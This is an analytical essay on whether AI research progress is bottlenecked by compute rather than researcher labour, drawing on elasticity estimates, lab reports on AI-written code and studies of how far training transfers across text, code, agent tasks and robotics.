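AI companies don't publish their failed experiments, but their spending gives some idea of how much they rely on experimenting. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only a tenth of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The total comes from documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs itself. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even at the top of all three ranges, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, just under a quarter of the total.

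*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final training runs took about 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, although each company spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did. Companies behind the leaders should need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works, so final runs should take a larger share of their spending. MiniMax's share fits that prediction, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends on a rough guess about one family of models, and falls to 12% without that guess.

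The rest of the money paid for AI-written training data and models that the companies never released, as well as for testing ideas. A company may spend heavily on experiments because it can't make progress without them, or because they are cheaper than hiring more researchers. A large budget for experiments therefore doesn't show that more research labour couldn't replace them. Economists tell the two reasons apart by looking at what companies do when prices change.

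### What companies bought as computing got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research compute and staff. Roughly, σ is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. They estimated it from this equation:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. Compute and staff are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the company keeps the same amount of compute per researcher when σ = 0. It buys ten times as much per researcher when σ = 1, and about 380 times as much when σ = 2.58.

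The data covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, in 27 observations that each describe one company in one year. Much of it is rough. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites rather than company accounts. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that one press report gave for OpenAI in 2024.

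The equation gave σ = 2.58, which would make researchers and computing strong substitutes. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of nearly full-size experiments a company could run, and got σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

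The two versions give different results because they use different prices. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more computing per employee, so they appeared to be substituting computing for labour. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of nearly that size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing even as the price of such experiments rose, which probably means they had no good replacement for computing.

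Both estimates are fragile. The first depends on how Whitfill and Wu measure the price of computing. They say all their robustness checks give similar results, but one alternative price measure lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1. With data from 2020 onwards only, σ is 1.49, and the margin of error includes 1. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so the number of large experiments a company can run never changes. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

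A σ below 1 is equivalent to a negative ρ, so extra labour could speed up research only up to a limit. That limit would eventually stop a software intelligence explosion, unless each discovery made the next so much easier that research would accelerate even with a fixed human staff, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If σ is only a little below 1, however, the limit could be a long way off. Some forecasts leave the problem out. Tadepalli didn't model experiment compute, so the results of his simulations hold only if a shortage of experiments doesn't hold back progress.

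The second version includes a number, x, that measures how well researchers can predict the results of large runs from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, x is 1,000 and the company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, in which case its value doesn't affect their result. But if AI researchers were better than people at making these predictions, x would rise and research labour would make up for some of the missing computing power.

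### How much computing past discoveries took

Peter Barnett (2025) took a more direct approach in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. (He is a researcher at MIRI, not the Matthew Barnett whose talk set out the three questions.) He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the computing used for the experiments in the original paper and noted how powerful the researchers' hardware was. The examples below give that power as an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used AI chip.

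| Innovation | Operations in the published experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | 0.1 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a training run's memory needs over many chips (2019) | negligible | 50 |
| Shazeer's gated layers (2020) | 5.6 × 10^20 | 1.4 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute a central step of the Transformer (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling (2022) | 1.05 × 10^23 | not available |

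Peter Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under each of two strict limits on computing power. About half needed no more operations than training GPT-2 did, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s, which a university department could own. The Transformer would have fallen well within both limits. The Chinchilla correction took about 2,600 times as many operations as the Transformer and would have exceeded the first limit.

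These figures favour the insight view, but they come from papers, which describe experiments that worked. If researchers try fifty ideas for each success, an innovation could take many times the computing power its paper reports. Later tests at larger scale often appear in other papers or go unpublished. The catalogue also omits post-training and anything that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic kept secret, and it counts every innovation equally, although a few probably account for most of the gain in efficiency. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to save computing power, so some could probably have managed with less.

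Discoveries are also taking more computing. Excluding innovations that needed almost none, the number of operations used to develop each one grew about 2.5-fold a year. The computing that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips alone don't explain the rise. Researchers may have used up the ideas that work at small scale, or may have run bigger tests because they could afford to. If the trend continued to 2028, the typical innovation would take 10^24 operations, about ten times as many as the Chinchilla research used.

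### What happened as AI did more of the research

Past data come only from human researchers working with chips. Since 2025, AI companies have been adding large amounts of AI labour to their research, which should provide more evidence about what happens when labour grows faster than computing.

Anthropic has published the most figures. Its report *When AI builds itself* states that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software in May 2026. In the second quarter, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that the newest model had quadrupled their output. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported in September that, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development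 work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

None of these numbers measures research speed. If researchers handed over 26% of their work and did the rest no faster than before, their output would rise by at most 35%. The true gain could be larger because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, but it can't be calculated from the share alone. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports Anthropic's own judgement in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

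Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has shown how eight times as much code could fit with less than twice the speed. His calculation has two steps:

1. Researchers spend perhaps half their time on code and half on reading, planning and discussion. If AI multiplies the code by eight and leaves the other half unchanged, a standard economic formula gives a rise in each researcher's output of 8^0.5, or about 2.8-fold.
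2. Research also needs computing power. By one estimate, its overall pace rises with labour to the power of 0.55. A 2.8-fold rise in labour on the same chips therefore speeds up research about 1.8-fold.

The first step is surprisingly robust, since the result stayed between about 2.6 and 3.1 when Kwa varied how easily code could replace other work. The second step is weaker evidence, because the exponent of 0.55 is itself a guess about how far labour can make up for computing power. It also assumes that σ is exactly 1. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his model and conclusions.

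Lines of code can overstate output because AI tends to use more lines for the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If AI inflates Anthropic's line count to a similar degree, researchers' output has risen only about twofold. Staff also ask AI for things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks, which are convenient but contribute little to research. AI may produce code faster than people can check it, too, and Anthropic says human review has become a new bottleneck.

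The count of lines has since risen much further. In the third quarter, Anthropic's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026. By Kwa's formula, research would be moving almost three times as fast. The pace may have changed dramatically within weeks of Anthropic's August judgement, but it seems more likely that lines of code have become an even worse guide to it.

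Surveys have a different weakness, since people are bad at judging their own speed. In the METR trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that error, and today's models are far better. Anthropic still expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below the fourfold figure from its poll.

In October 2026, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. The following month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different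 view. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Both statements could be true. AI may have supplied the extra research labour needed to keep progress steady as ideas got harder to find. Kavukcuoglu was also talking partly about faster releases, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. But if the two statements conflict, an index the company tracked over time deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. The October finding is roughly what we would expect if the compute view were right. It isn't strong evidence for that view, because much of the extra labour went into writing code, and a lack of code may not have been what was limiting the research.

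AI researchers also run on the chips that experiments need, so a company that uses them to make up for scarce computing has less left for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 OpenAI statement that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The starting share was probably tiny.

### How good AI is at choosing experiments

AI researchers would save the most computing if they could tell which experiments are worth running. Anthropic tested its models' research judgement using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It gave each model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another model, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the AI's or the researcher's idea was better. The best model of November 2025 was judged to have the better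 idea in 51% of cases, and the best of April 2026 in 64%.

Those moments make the AI look better than it is, because Anthropic picked cases in which the person had chosen badly. In 127 other cases, where the person's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models could often catch a mistake but seldom improved on a good decision. A company could still save computing power by using AI to spot failing lines of work early.

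In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could achieve if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments themselves, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring method.

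But the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. More labour had produced a much better answer at small scale, but the company still needed large experiments to find out whether that answer was useful. This is only one case, and human researchers' small-scale results often fail to carry over too.

### Discoveries that need only a proof

In the autumn of 2026, AI made some discoveries about algorithms almost entirely by reasoning. The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, is one of the most widely used calculations in computing. For decades, the best methods took a number of steps proportional to n log n for a signal with n points. On October 6, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes very slightly fewer, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November,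 the company proved that the minimum in the standard model of such calculations is about n times the square root of log n. A proof-checking program has verified this result, and Andreas Maier discusses it in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026).

The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the smallest total weight that connect every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it uses no randomness. Researchers had looked for such a method for decades. Khanna and his co-authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that they had verified and simplified the work themselves.

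Testing these ideas did not require a large computer, because a correct proof covers every possible input. Where ideas can be tested by proof, more AI labour can produce more discoveries with hardly any experiments.

Some AI research is like this. In Peter Barnett's catalogue, 13 of the 36 innovations are faster ways of doing mathematically equivalent calculations. Researchers can work out on paper that the trained model will be just as good, and need only a short run to measure the speed. Of the nine innovations that used a negligible number of operations, eight were of this kind. Some still needed many chips for the short run, such as a method of dividing a model among chips that used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

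AI is already superhuman at some of this work. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a small training program without changing what it does. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting program leaves far more room for improvement than real training software, so a company couldn't expect its own training runs to speed up 52-fold. In a more realistic example that Whitfill and Wu mention, discoveries by Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%.

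Rewrites of this kind can also bring only limited gains. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, a perfect rewrite could only double its speed. Larger gains have to come from models that learn more from each calculation, and nobody can yet prove mathematically that a change will achieve this. Whether a new design or optimizer helps depends on patterns in human language and on how billions of parameters interact during training. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more where checking results takes few resources, as in making models run faster, than where it takes many, as in designing new architectures.

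An AI that can solve famous mathematical problems might also develop a theory of training good enough to replace many experiments. Even a partial theory that only showed which small-scale results hold at large scale would raise x in Whitfill and Wu's model, and could let a company skip most of its biggest tests. Nothing close to this exists yet, and even for Shazeer's gated layers, theory lagged years behind practice. AI's recent successes in mathematics are a reason to expect faster progress towards such a theory, but they don't show that one is possible.

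Experiments play the larger role in Anthropic's description of its research. Anthropic says that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at all three, but on this account the pace of research depends on how fast a company can run experiments, so even excellent AI researchers would want more chips.

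### An experiment that would settle it

The evidence so far is hard to interpret because labour and computing have grown together. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies separate their effects by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Some teams might get ten times the usual labour, some ten times the usual experiment compute, some both and some neither. All would have the same goal, such as reducing the compute needed to train a model to a certain standard. The company would then have to try each team's best method in a much larger training run, to catch methods that work only at small scale.

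The extra labour has to be very large for the results to be informative. The table shows how much faster a team should progress with extra labour and the same compute, if both inputs start out equally important.

| Elasticity σ | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Whitfill and Wu's second estimate) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.71 (the manufacturing estimate, ρ = −0.4) | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
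| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's first estimate) | 1.5 | 4.6 | 330 |

Doubling a team's labour would show whether extra researchers are completely useless, but it could hardly distinguish the other three cases. A company could test a much larger increase by giving a team 1,000 times as many AI agents, which would be impossible with people. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in the trial as a cheaper substitute for human labour, and it is also the kind of labour that would drive a software intelligence explosion. The company would have to count the chips that run the agents separately from those that run the experiments. It would also need many teams, because a single lucky idea could decide any one team's result.

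Researchers outside the companies could run a small version of this test. Auto-Research Arena already gives AI agents a fixed number of short training experiments, and its designers could vary the number of agents and the number of experiments independently. That would show how far labour can replace computing power in research on small models, but not whether the discoveries would also work in large ones.

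The easiest option Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. A company could do this in an afternoon. But the answers would be guesses about productivity, and people in this field have often guessed wrong about it. Asking about doubling also can't distinguish between the views that matter most.

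## How far learning carries over in language, code and office work

Transfer can partly make up for a shortage of data about work that is rarely recorded. A model pre-trained on a lot of English text has already processed lists, conditions and instructions, so it should need fewer examples to learn a programming language than an untrained model. Researchers can express this saving as an amount of data. If a pre-trained model needs 1 million characters of code to reach a standard that an untrained model reaches with 100 million, pre-training has replaced the other 99 million.

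### A formula for transfer

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer this way at OpenAI. They trained Transformers of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from scratch, and others had first read English text. Where code was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters. D_T, the effective data transferred, is the extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without pretraining on English. For transfer from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

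Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, about as much as a short book:

| Parameters | Python for fine-tuning (characters) | Data transferred, by the formula (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 300,000 | 142 million |
| 40 million | 3 million | 215 million |
| 400 million | 300,000 | about 340 million |

Ten times as much Python raises the transferred data 1.5-fold, and a ten times larger model raises it 2.4-fold. Matching the larger model's gain with Python alone would take roughly 130 times as much Python, which Hernandez and colleagues round to 100. The formula is only approximate. For the first row, the transferred data read from the measured curves is nearer 300 million characters, about twice the calculated figure.

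If this pattern holds more widely, companies that build larger models for other reasons will also need less of the data that is scarce. But transfer matters less as the model gets more data from the target task. In the first row, training on English is equivalent to about 470 times as much Python as the model was given, and in the second only about 70 times as much.

Most of the benefit that training on English text gave models on Python was probably real transfer, rather than the result of Python already in that text. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by adding about as much Python to the text as would have explained their larger models' performance. If Python already in the text had been the whole explanation, this should have doubled the effective data, but the effective data rose 4.5-fold.

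Related data helped less than the researchers expected. Replacing half the English pre-training data with other programming languages raised the estimated benefit only about tenfold for a model the size of GPT-3 with almost no Python data. Pre-training could even do harm, since small models with plenty of Python data did worse if they had first been trained on English.

### What limits the formula

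Hernandez and colleagues tested only transfer from text to Python, and they did not test reinforcement learning. Their formula also leaves out the amount of pre-training, so it can't show whether pre-training on more English would ever make Python examples unnecessary.

Matthew Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tried to fill that gap with a formula from earlier research on images:

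L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

L is the model's prediction error on the scarce task, p is the number of pre-training steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. E is error that no training can remove. The important term is G, the transfer gap. As pre-training grows without limit, A × p^−α shrinks to zero but G remains, and only more fine-tuning data can reduce the error G contributes.

Barnett took 15 versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in pre-training, and fine-tuned them on five kinds of data. The table compares two ways of improving the finished model, based on his fitted constants. It gives the share of the remaining learnable error (L minus E) that each would remove.

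| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap G | Unlimited further pre-training | Ten times more fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 20% | 13% |
| Company emails | 0.60 | 18% | 31% |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 7% | 25% |
| Biographies from an invented world | 2.57 | 2% | 25% |
| Genome of a cat | 0.55 | 2% | 41% |

Unlimited pre-training would beat ten times more data only for mathematics papers. The invented biographies are similar to the private customer records a company might work with, because a model can't learn the facts in either from general text. Barnett thinks the genome's small gap reflects how little learnable structure a genome has, rather than how much English helps with it.

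These figures come from one fairly small model and very small fine-tuning sets, and Barnett dropped model size from the formula because testing it would have cost too much. His version therefore supplements the 2021 law more than it replaces it. Neither formula covers reinforcement learning, which companies now rely on for much of their progress.

### How much text is left

Transfer from text also depends on having enough text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. In 2022 they had estimated that high-quality text would run out by 2024, but researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than books and papers, and that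 models could benefit from training on the same text several times.

The 300 trillion figure already allows for those repeated readings. Depue used the same number in 2026. If he took it from this estimate, multiplying it by four to allow for repetition would count the repetition twice.

Kim and colleagues cite growth of about 3% a year in the supply of web text, while pre-training compute grows fourfold a year. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists good code, mathematics, medicine and languages other than English as especially short of data.

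Instead of finding more text, developers could keep enlarging models while holding the text fixed. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would be equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before the gains levelled off. Developers can also get more from scarce text by repeating it. Kim and colleagues gave a partly trained model 4 billion tokens of mathematics, repeated the text and averaged several models. The result beat ordinary training on the full 73 billion tokens. But *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best settings can require a very long series of training steps that must run one after another. Extra chips can't remove all of that delay, and the experiments went no higher than 1.5 billion parameters.

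Synthetic data, meaning data written by AI, works best where a computer can check it. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of making such data, since the model learns from its own successful attempts. Forethought adds that training on AI-written data alone often works less well than mixing it with human writing. Repeating a text in training gets more out of what it contains, and synthetic data extends skills that someone can already check. Transfer would go further than either by letting practice in one field replace practice in another.

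### Whether practice in mathematics helps elsewhere

Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because answers are easy to grade. If the resulting skill carried over to law or accounting, the lack of practice tasks in those fields would matter much less.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that excelled at mathematics had not improved in other fields. To find out why, the researchers trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone in two ways. One version imitated correct solutions written by a larger model. The other used reinforcement learning on the same problems, with a reward for each correct final answer. The average scores were:

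| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Imitation improved the model's mathematics but weakened simpler skills such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. Reinforcement learning improved all three groups. This is probably because reinforcement learning strengthens solutions the model could already produce, while imitation makes the model write more like another model. This explanation fits measurements showing that reinforcement learning changed the model's outputs far less than imitation did.

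Some of the apparent transfer may be better answer formatting. Two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from a planning test on which the original model scored only 10.7, and imitation raised that score just as much. An untuned model can fail such a test because it doesn't present its answer in the required form. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that training a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements raised its score on a standard mathematics test from 13% to 65%. Imitation raised the score to 55%, largely by teaching the model the answer format, and reinforcement learning added the last ten points. Qwen's programming score is better evidence of transfer, since it rose from 29.7 to 40.6 with reinforcement learning and fell to 21.9 with imitation.

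How far a skill carries over also depends on the field it is applied to. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,000 problems from each of six fields, one field at a time. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on another field. They improved much less at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will output, and reading tables unless they trained on those tasks directly. The researchers suspect that the models had already learned a lot about the first three fields in pre-training, and that almost any further training brought this knowledge out.

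A further test supports that explanation. On problems from a mathematics competition, their smaller trained model was much more likely than the untrained model to succeed on one attempt, but the untrained model caught up when both had 64 attempts. Practice had made the model more reliable at solving problems it could already sometimes solve. On logic puzzles, which are probably rarer in pre-training data, practice also let models solve problems that the untrained ones could not.

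Training in other fields helped least on difficult problems. A separate model trained mainly on mathematics scored 47.5% on the competition problems, while the researchers' own large model, trained in all six fields, scored 34.9%. On one kind of logic puzzle, the mathematics model scored 0.5% and the broadly trained model 45.2%. The broadly trained model had been trained on such puzzles, so the comparison doesn't measure general intelligence, but it does show that the mathematics model's skill didn't carry over to them.

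Later experiments also found that transfer works better from chat to mathematics than the reverse. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on mathematics with training on ordinary chat requests, where a second model scores the answers. Chat training improved mathematics nearly as much as mathematics training did. Answers to open-ended requests improved properly only when the model practised on such requests and was scored for quality as well as correctness. Training on easily graded tasks such as mathematics therefore seems least able to improve the work that is hardest to grade.

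The evidence on mathematics conflicts. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training on mathematics helped in every other field tested, but training on other fields did little for mathematics and sometimes harmed it. The paper compares guaranteed minimum accuracy instead of ordinary test scores, which may explain part of the conflict. The most isolated field it tested was writing database queries, an everyday office skill.

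### Agents in unfamiliar surroundings

Office work usually takes many steps, and the worker has to find information and use software. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between tasks of this kind. They trained models in one of five environments and tried them in the other four. The environments were an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world.

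Transfer was strong within an environment but weak between environments. A model that had practised only easy shopping tasks improved by 60 points on hard ones. The 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 41 points in environments where it had practised and 3.4 in unfamiliar ones. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 3.3 points in unfamiliar environments, so more than doubling the model's size made almost no difference there.

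Some individual effects were much larger than the averages. Practice with a search engine raised the larger model's shopping score by 18 points, because the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. Practice in the grid world cut its shopping score from 29 to 10, because the grid world lists the permitted actions at every step and the model had come to rely on that list. A human worker could pick up a similar bad habit, but would probably drop it after a few failed attempts.

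Training in a variety of environments helps. Xi and colleagues found that training on all five environments together gave good results in each. In *LatentGym* (2026), models trained in three environments earned 14% more reward in a fourth that was not used in training. *CrossEnv* (2026) reports gains on new combinations of familiar environments and on longer jobs. The training jobs took up to 14 tool calls, and two of the three model sizes tested improved on jobs that needed as many as 28. The smallest model got worse at the longer jobs late in training.

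All these experiments used models far smaller than the best commercial ones. Transfer from text grows with model size, and transfer from practice might too, but the comparison by Xi and colleagues shows no sign of this among small models.

### Why companies still buy so many environments

AI companies buy practice tasks one skill at a time, which suggests that skill does not carry over easily. If it did, a company could train a model on mathematics and a few kinds of office work, and the model would be able to do the rest. Forethought notes that OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, and that data suppliers have moved from casual workers to qualified experts. *The data black hole at the center of AI* lists job advertisements for legal experts to write realistic securities filings and for consultants to write market research.

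Limited transfer is the simplest explanation. In the experiments by Xi and colleagues, practising in an environment improved performance there about twelve times as much as practising elsewhere. A company that needs a model to prepare securities filings will therefore get most of the improvement by having the model practise on filings. Forethought's author also thinks that skills learned through reinforcement learning still generalise only to a fairly limited degree.

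But buying environments would make sense even if transfer were quite good, because a company can sell a small improvement in a common task to millions of customers. And since training on varied environments improves transfer, a company might buy a hundred of them to prepare its model for the thousands it can't buy. Heavy spending rules out near-perfect transfer, but it doesn't show how much skill carries over from a large and varied collection.

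If models can learn to handle unfamiliar work by training on a broad enough collection of environments, AI could enter many occupations at once instead of one at a time. Its progress could speed up across these occupations, including some for which nobody has built practice tasks.

### Mathematics and paid work

By late 2026, the best models were much better at advanced mathematics than at ordinary professional projects. The newsletter Latent Space reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and graphic design, and measures how often human judges consider the result at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores on this index of 41.3% for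 Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar gap in Epoch AI's own work, where none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

Weak transfer could explain this, since companies have given models far more practice in mathematics than in running an architectural project. But the two kinds of test also differ in other ways.

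A FrontierMath problem has one answer, whereas a client can reject a whole Remote Labor Index project over one bad component. Suppose a project has 20 steps, all of which must go right, and errors are independent. Raising the success rate per step from 83% to just under 96% would then raise the share of finished projects from about 2.5% to 41%. An AI could therefore score low on the Remote Labor Index even if it does each part of the work well. In Hong's results, GPT-6.2 Astra earned 65% of the available marks on average, but it would have scored zero if only tasks that met the employee standard had counted.

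*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) suggests further reasons why benchmarks make AI look more useful than it is. Designers choose tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for the tests. Real work also requires a model to gather context and use several tools. A new employee without access to old files and colleagues would struggle too, whatever their education. Results also depend on how people set up the model. In an earlier trial at Epoch AI, a researcher tried to get AI to do three tasks without help. He spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each, and said that more effort could have produced better results.

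Lack of knowledge is only part of the problem. Epoch AI had agents play Earthborne Rangers, a card game in which players build their own decks. The agents tried few kinds of deck, and newer models did not clearly try more. They still struggled when the researchers gave them a detailed strategy guide, which should have helped much more if they had lacked only knowledge of the game. They may have been poor at exploring, or at acting on advice over a long game, and practice in mathematics gives a model little experience of either.

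Comparing companies' models gives better evidence that mathematical skill carries over only partly. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 and set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability, but trailed it at software engineering, 164 to 167. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, roughly tie on Epoch AI's overall benchmark index, yet Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on Epoch AI's own work. If mathematical or general benchmark skill carried over fully, these differences should be small. The companies' choice of training tasks probably explains much of them, though how each model uses tools could matter too.

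AI agents are also improving quickly at paid work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, and that Fable 5 scored 15.8% in mid-2026, partly because of better software around the model. Fable 5.2 more than doubled that score within months, on projects as different as audio editing and technical drawing. Strong transfer would produce a broad rise like this, but so would buying many practice tasks in each of those fields, and the companies don't publish lists of the tasks they train their models on.

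## Whether robots can learn from video, simulation and human movement

Skills seem to carry over only partly between kinds of computer work, even though models can learn from trillions of words of text. Robots, which Matthew Barnett chose as his test case, have no comparable supply of training data, so their progress depends on how much they can learn from cheaper sources such as video, simulation and human movement.

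### Why robot data is expensive

Most robots that handle objects learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. An hour of data takes at least an hour of a trained operator's time and requires a robot that someone has to maintain. Robots also differ in shape, so a recording made on one may not suit another.

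Public collections are therefore small. *OpenWAM* (2026) lists 1,911 hours for Open X-Embodiment, which pools 49 datasets from many kinds of robot, and 2,976 hours for AgiBot World Beta. Together they contain fewer hours than one person spends awake in a year.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says that a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot within hours. If so, existing robots could already do a lot of useful work, and they mainly lack software that learns as efficiently as their operators.

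### What simulators get wrong

A company can run thousands of simulated robots at once, and none of them needs an operator. But a robot that practises in a simulator learns how the simulator behaves, which differs from how the world behaves. Researchers call the difference the reality gap. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes several parts of it:

| Part of the gap | What differs from reality | Typical result |
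|---|---|---|
| Observation | Lighting, materials, sensor noise, delays | The robot carries out a correct plan in the wrong place or at the wrong time |
| Dynamics | Weight, friction, stiffness, the response of motors | The arm overshoots, or objects slip and jam |
| Objective | What counts as success | The simulator accepts a part that would not hold in a real fixture |

Developers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality by measuring the real robot more carefully. They can also vary friction, weight and lighting at random during training, so that the robot learns movements that work across the whole range. Errors in simulating contact between objects are harder to fix. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), many simulators simplify contact to reduce computation, so a movement that looks right can be physically wrong. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) adds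 that robots trained this way don't learn to use touch well, which they need for turning an object in the hand.

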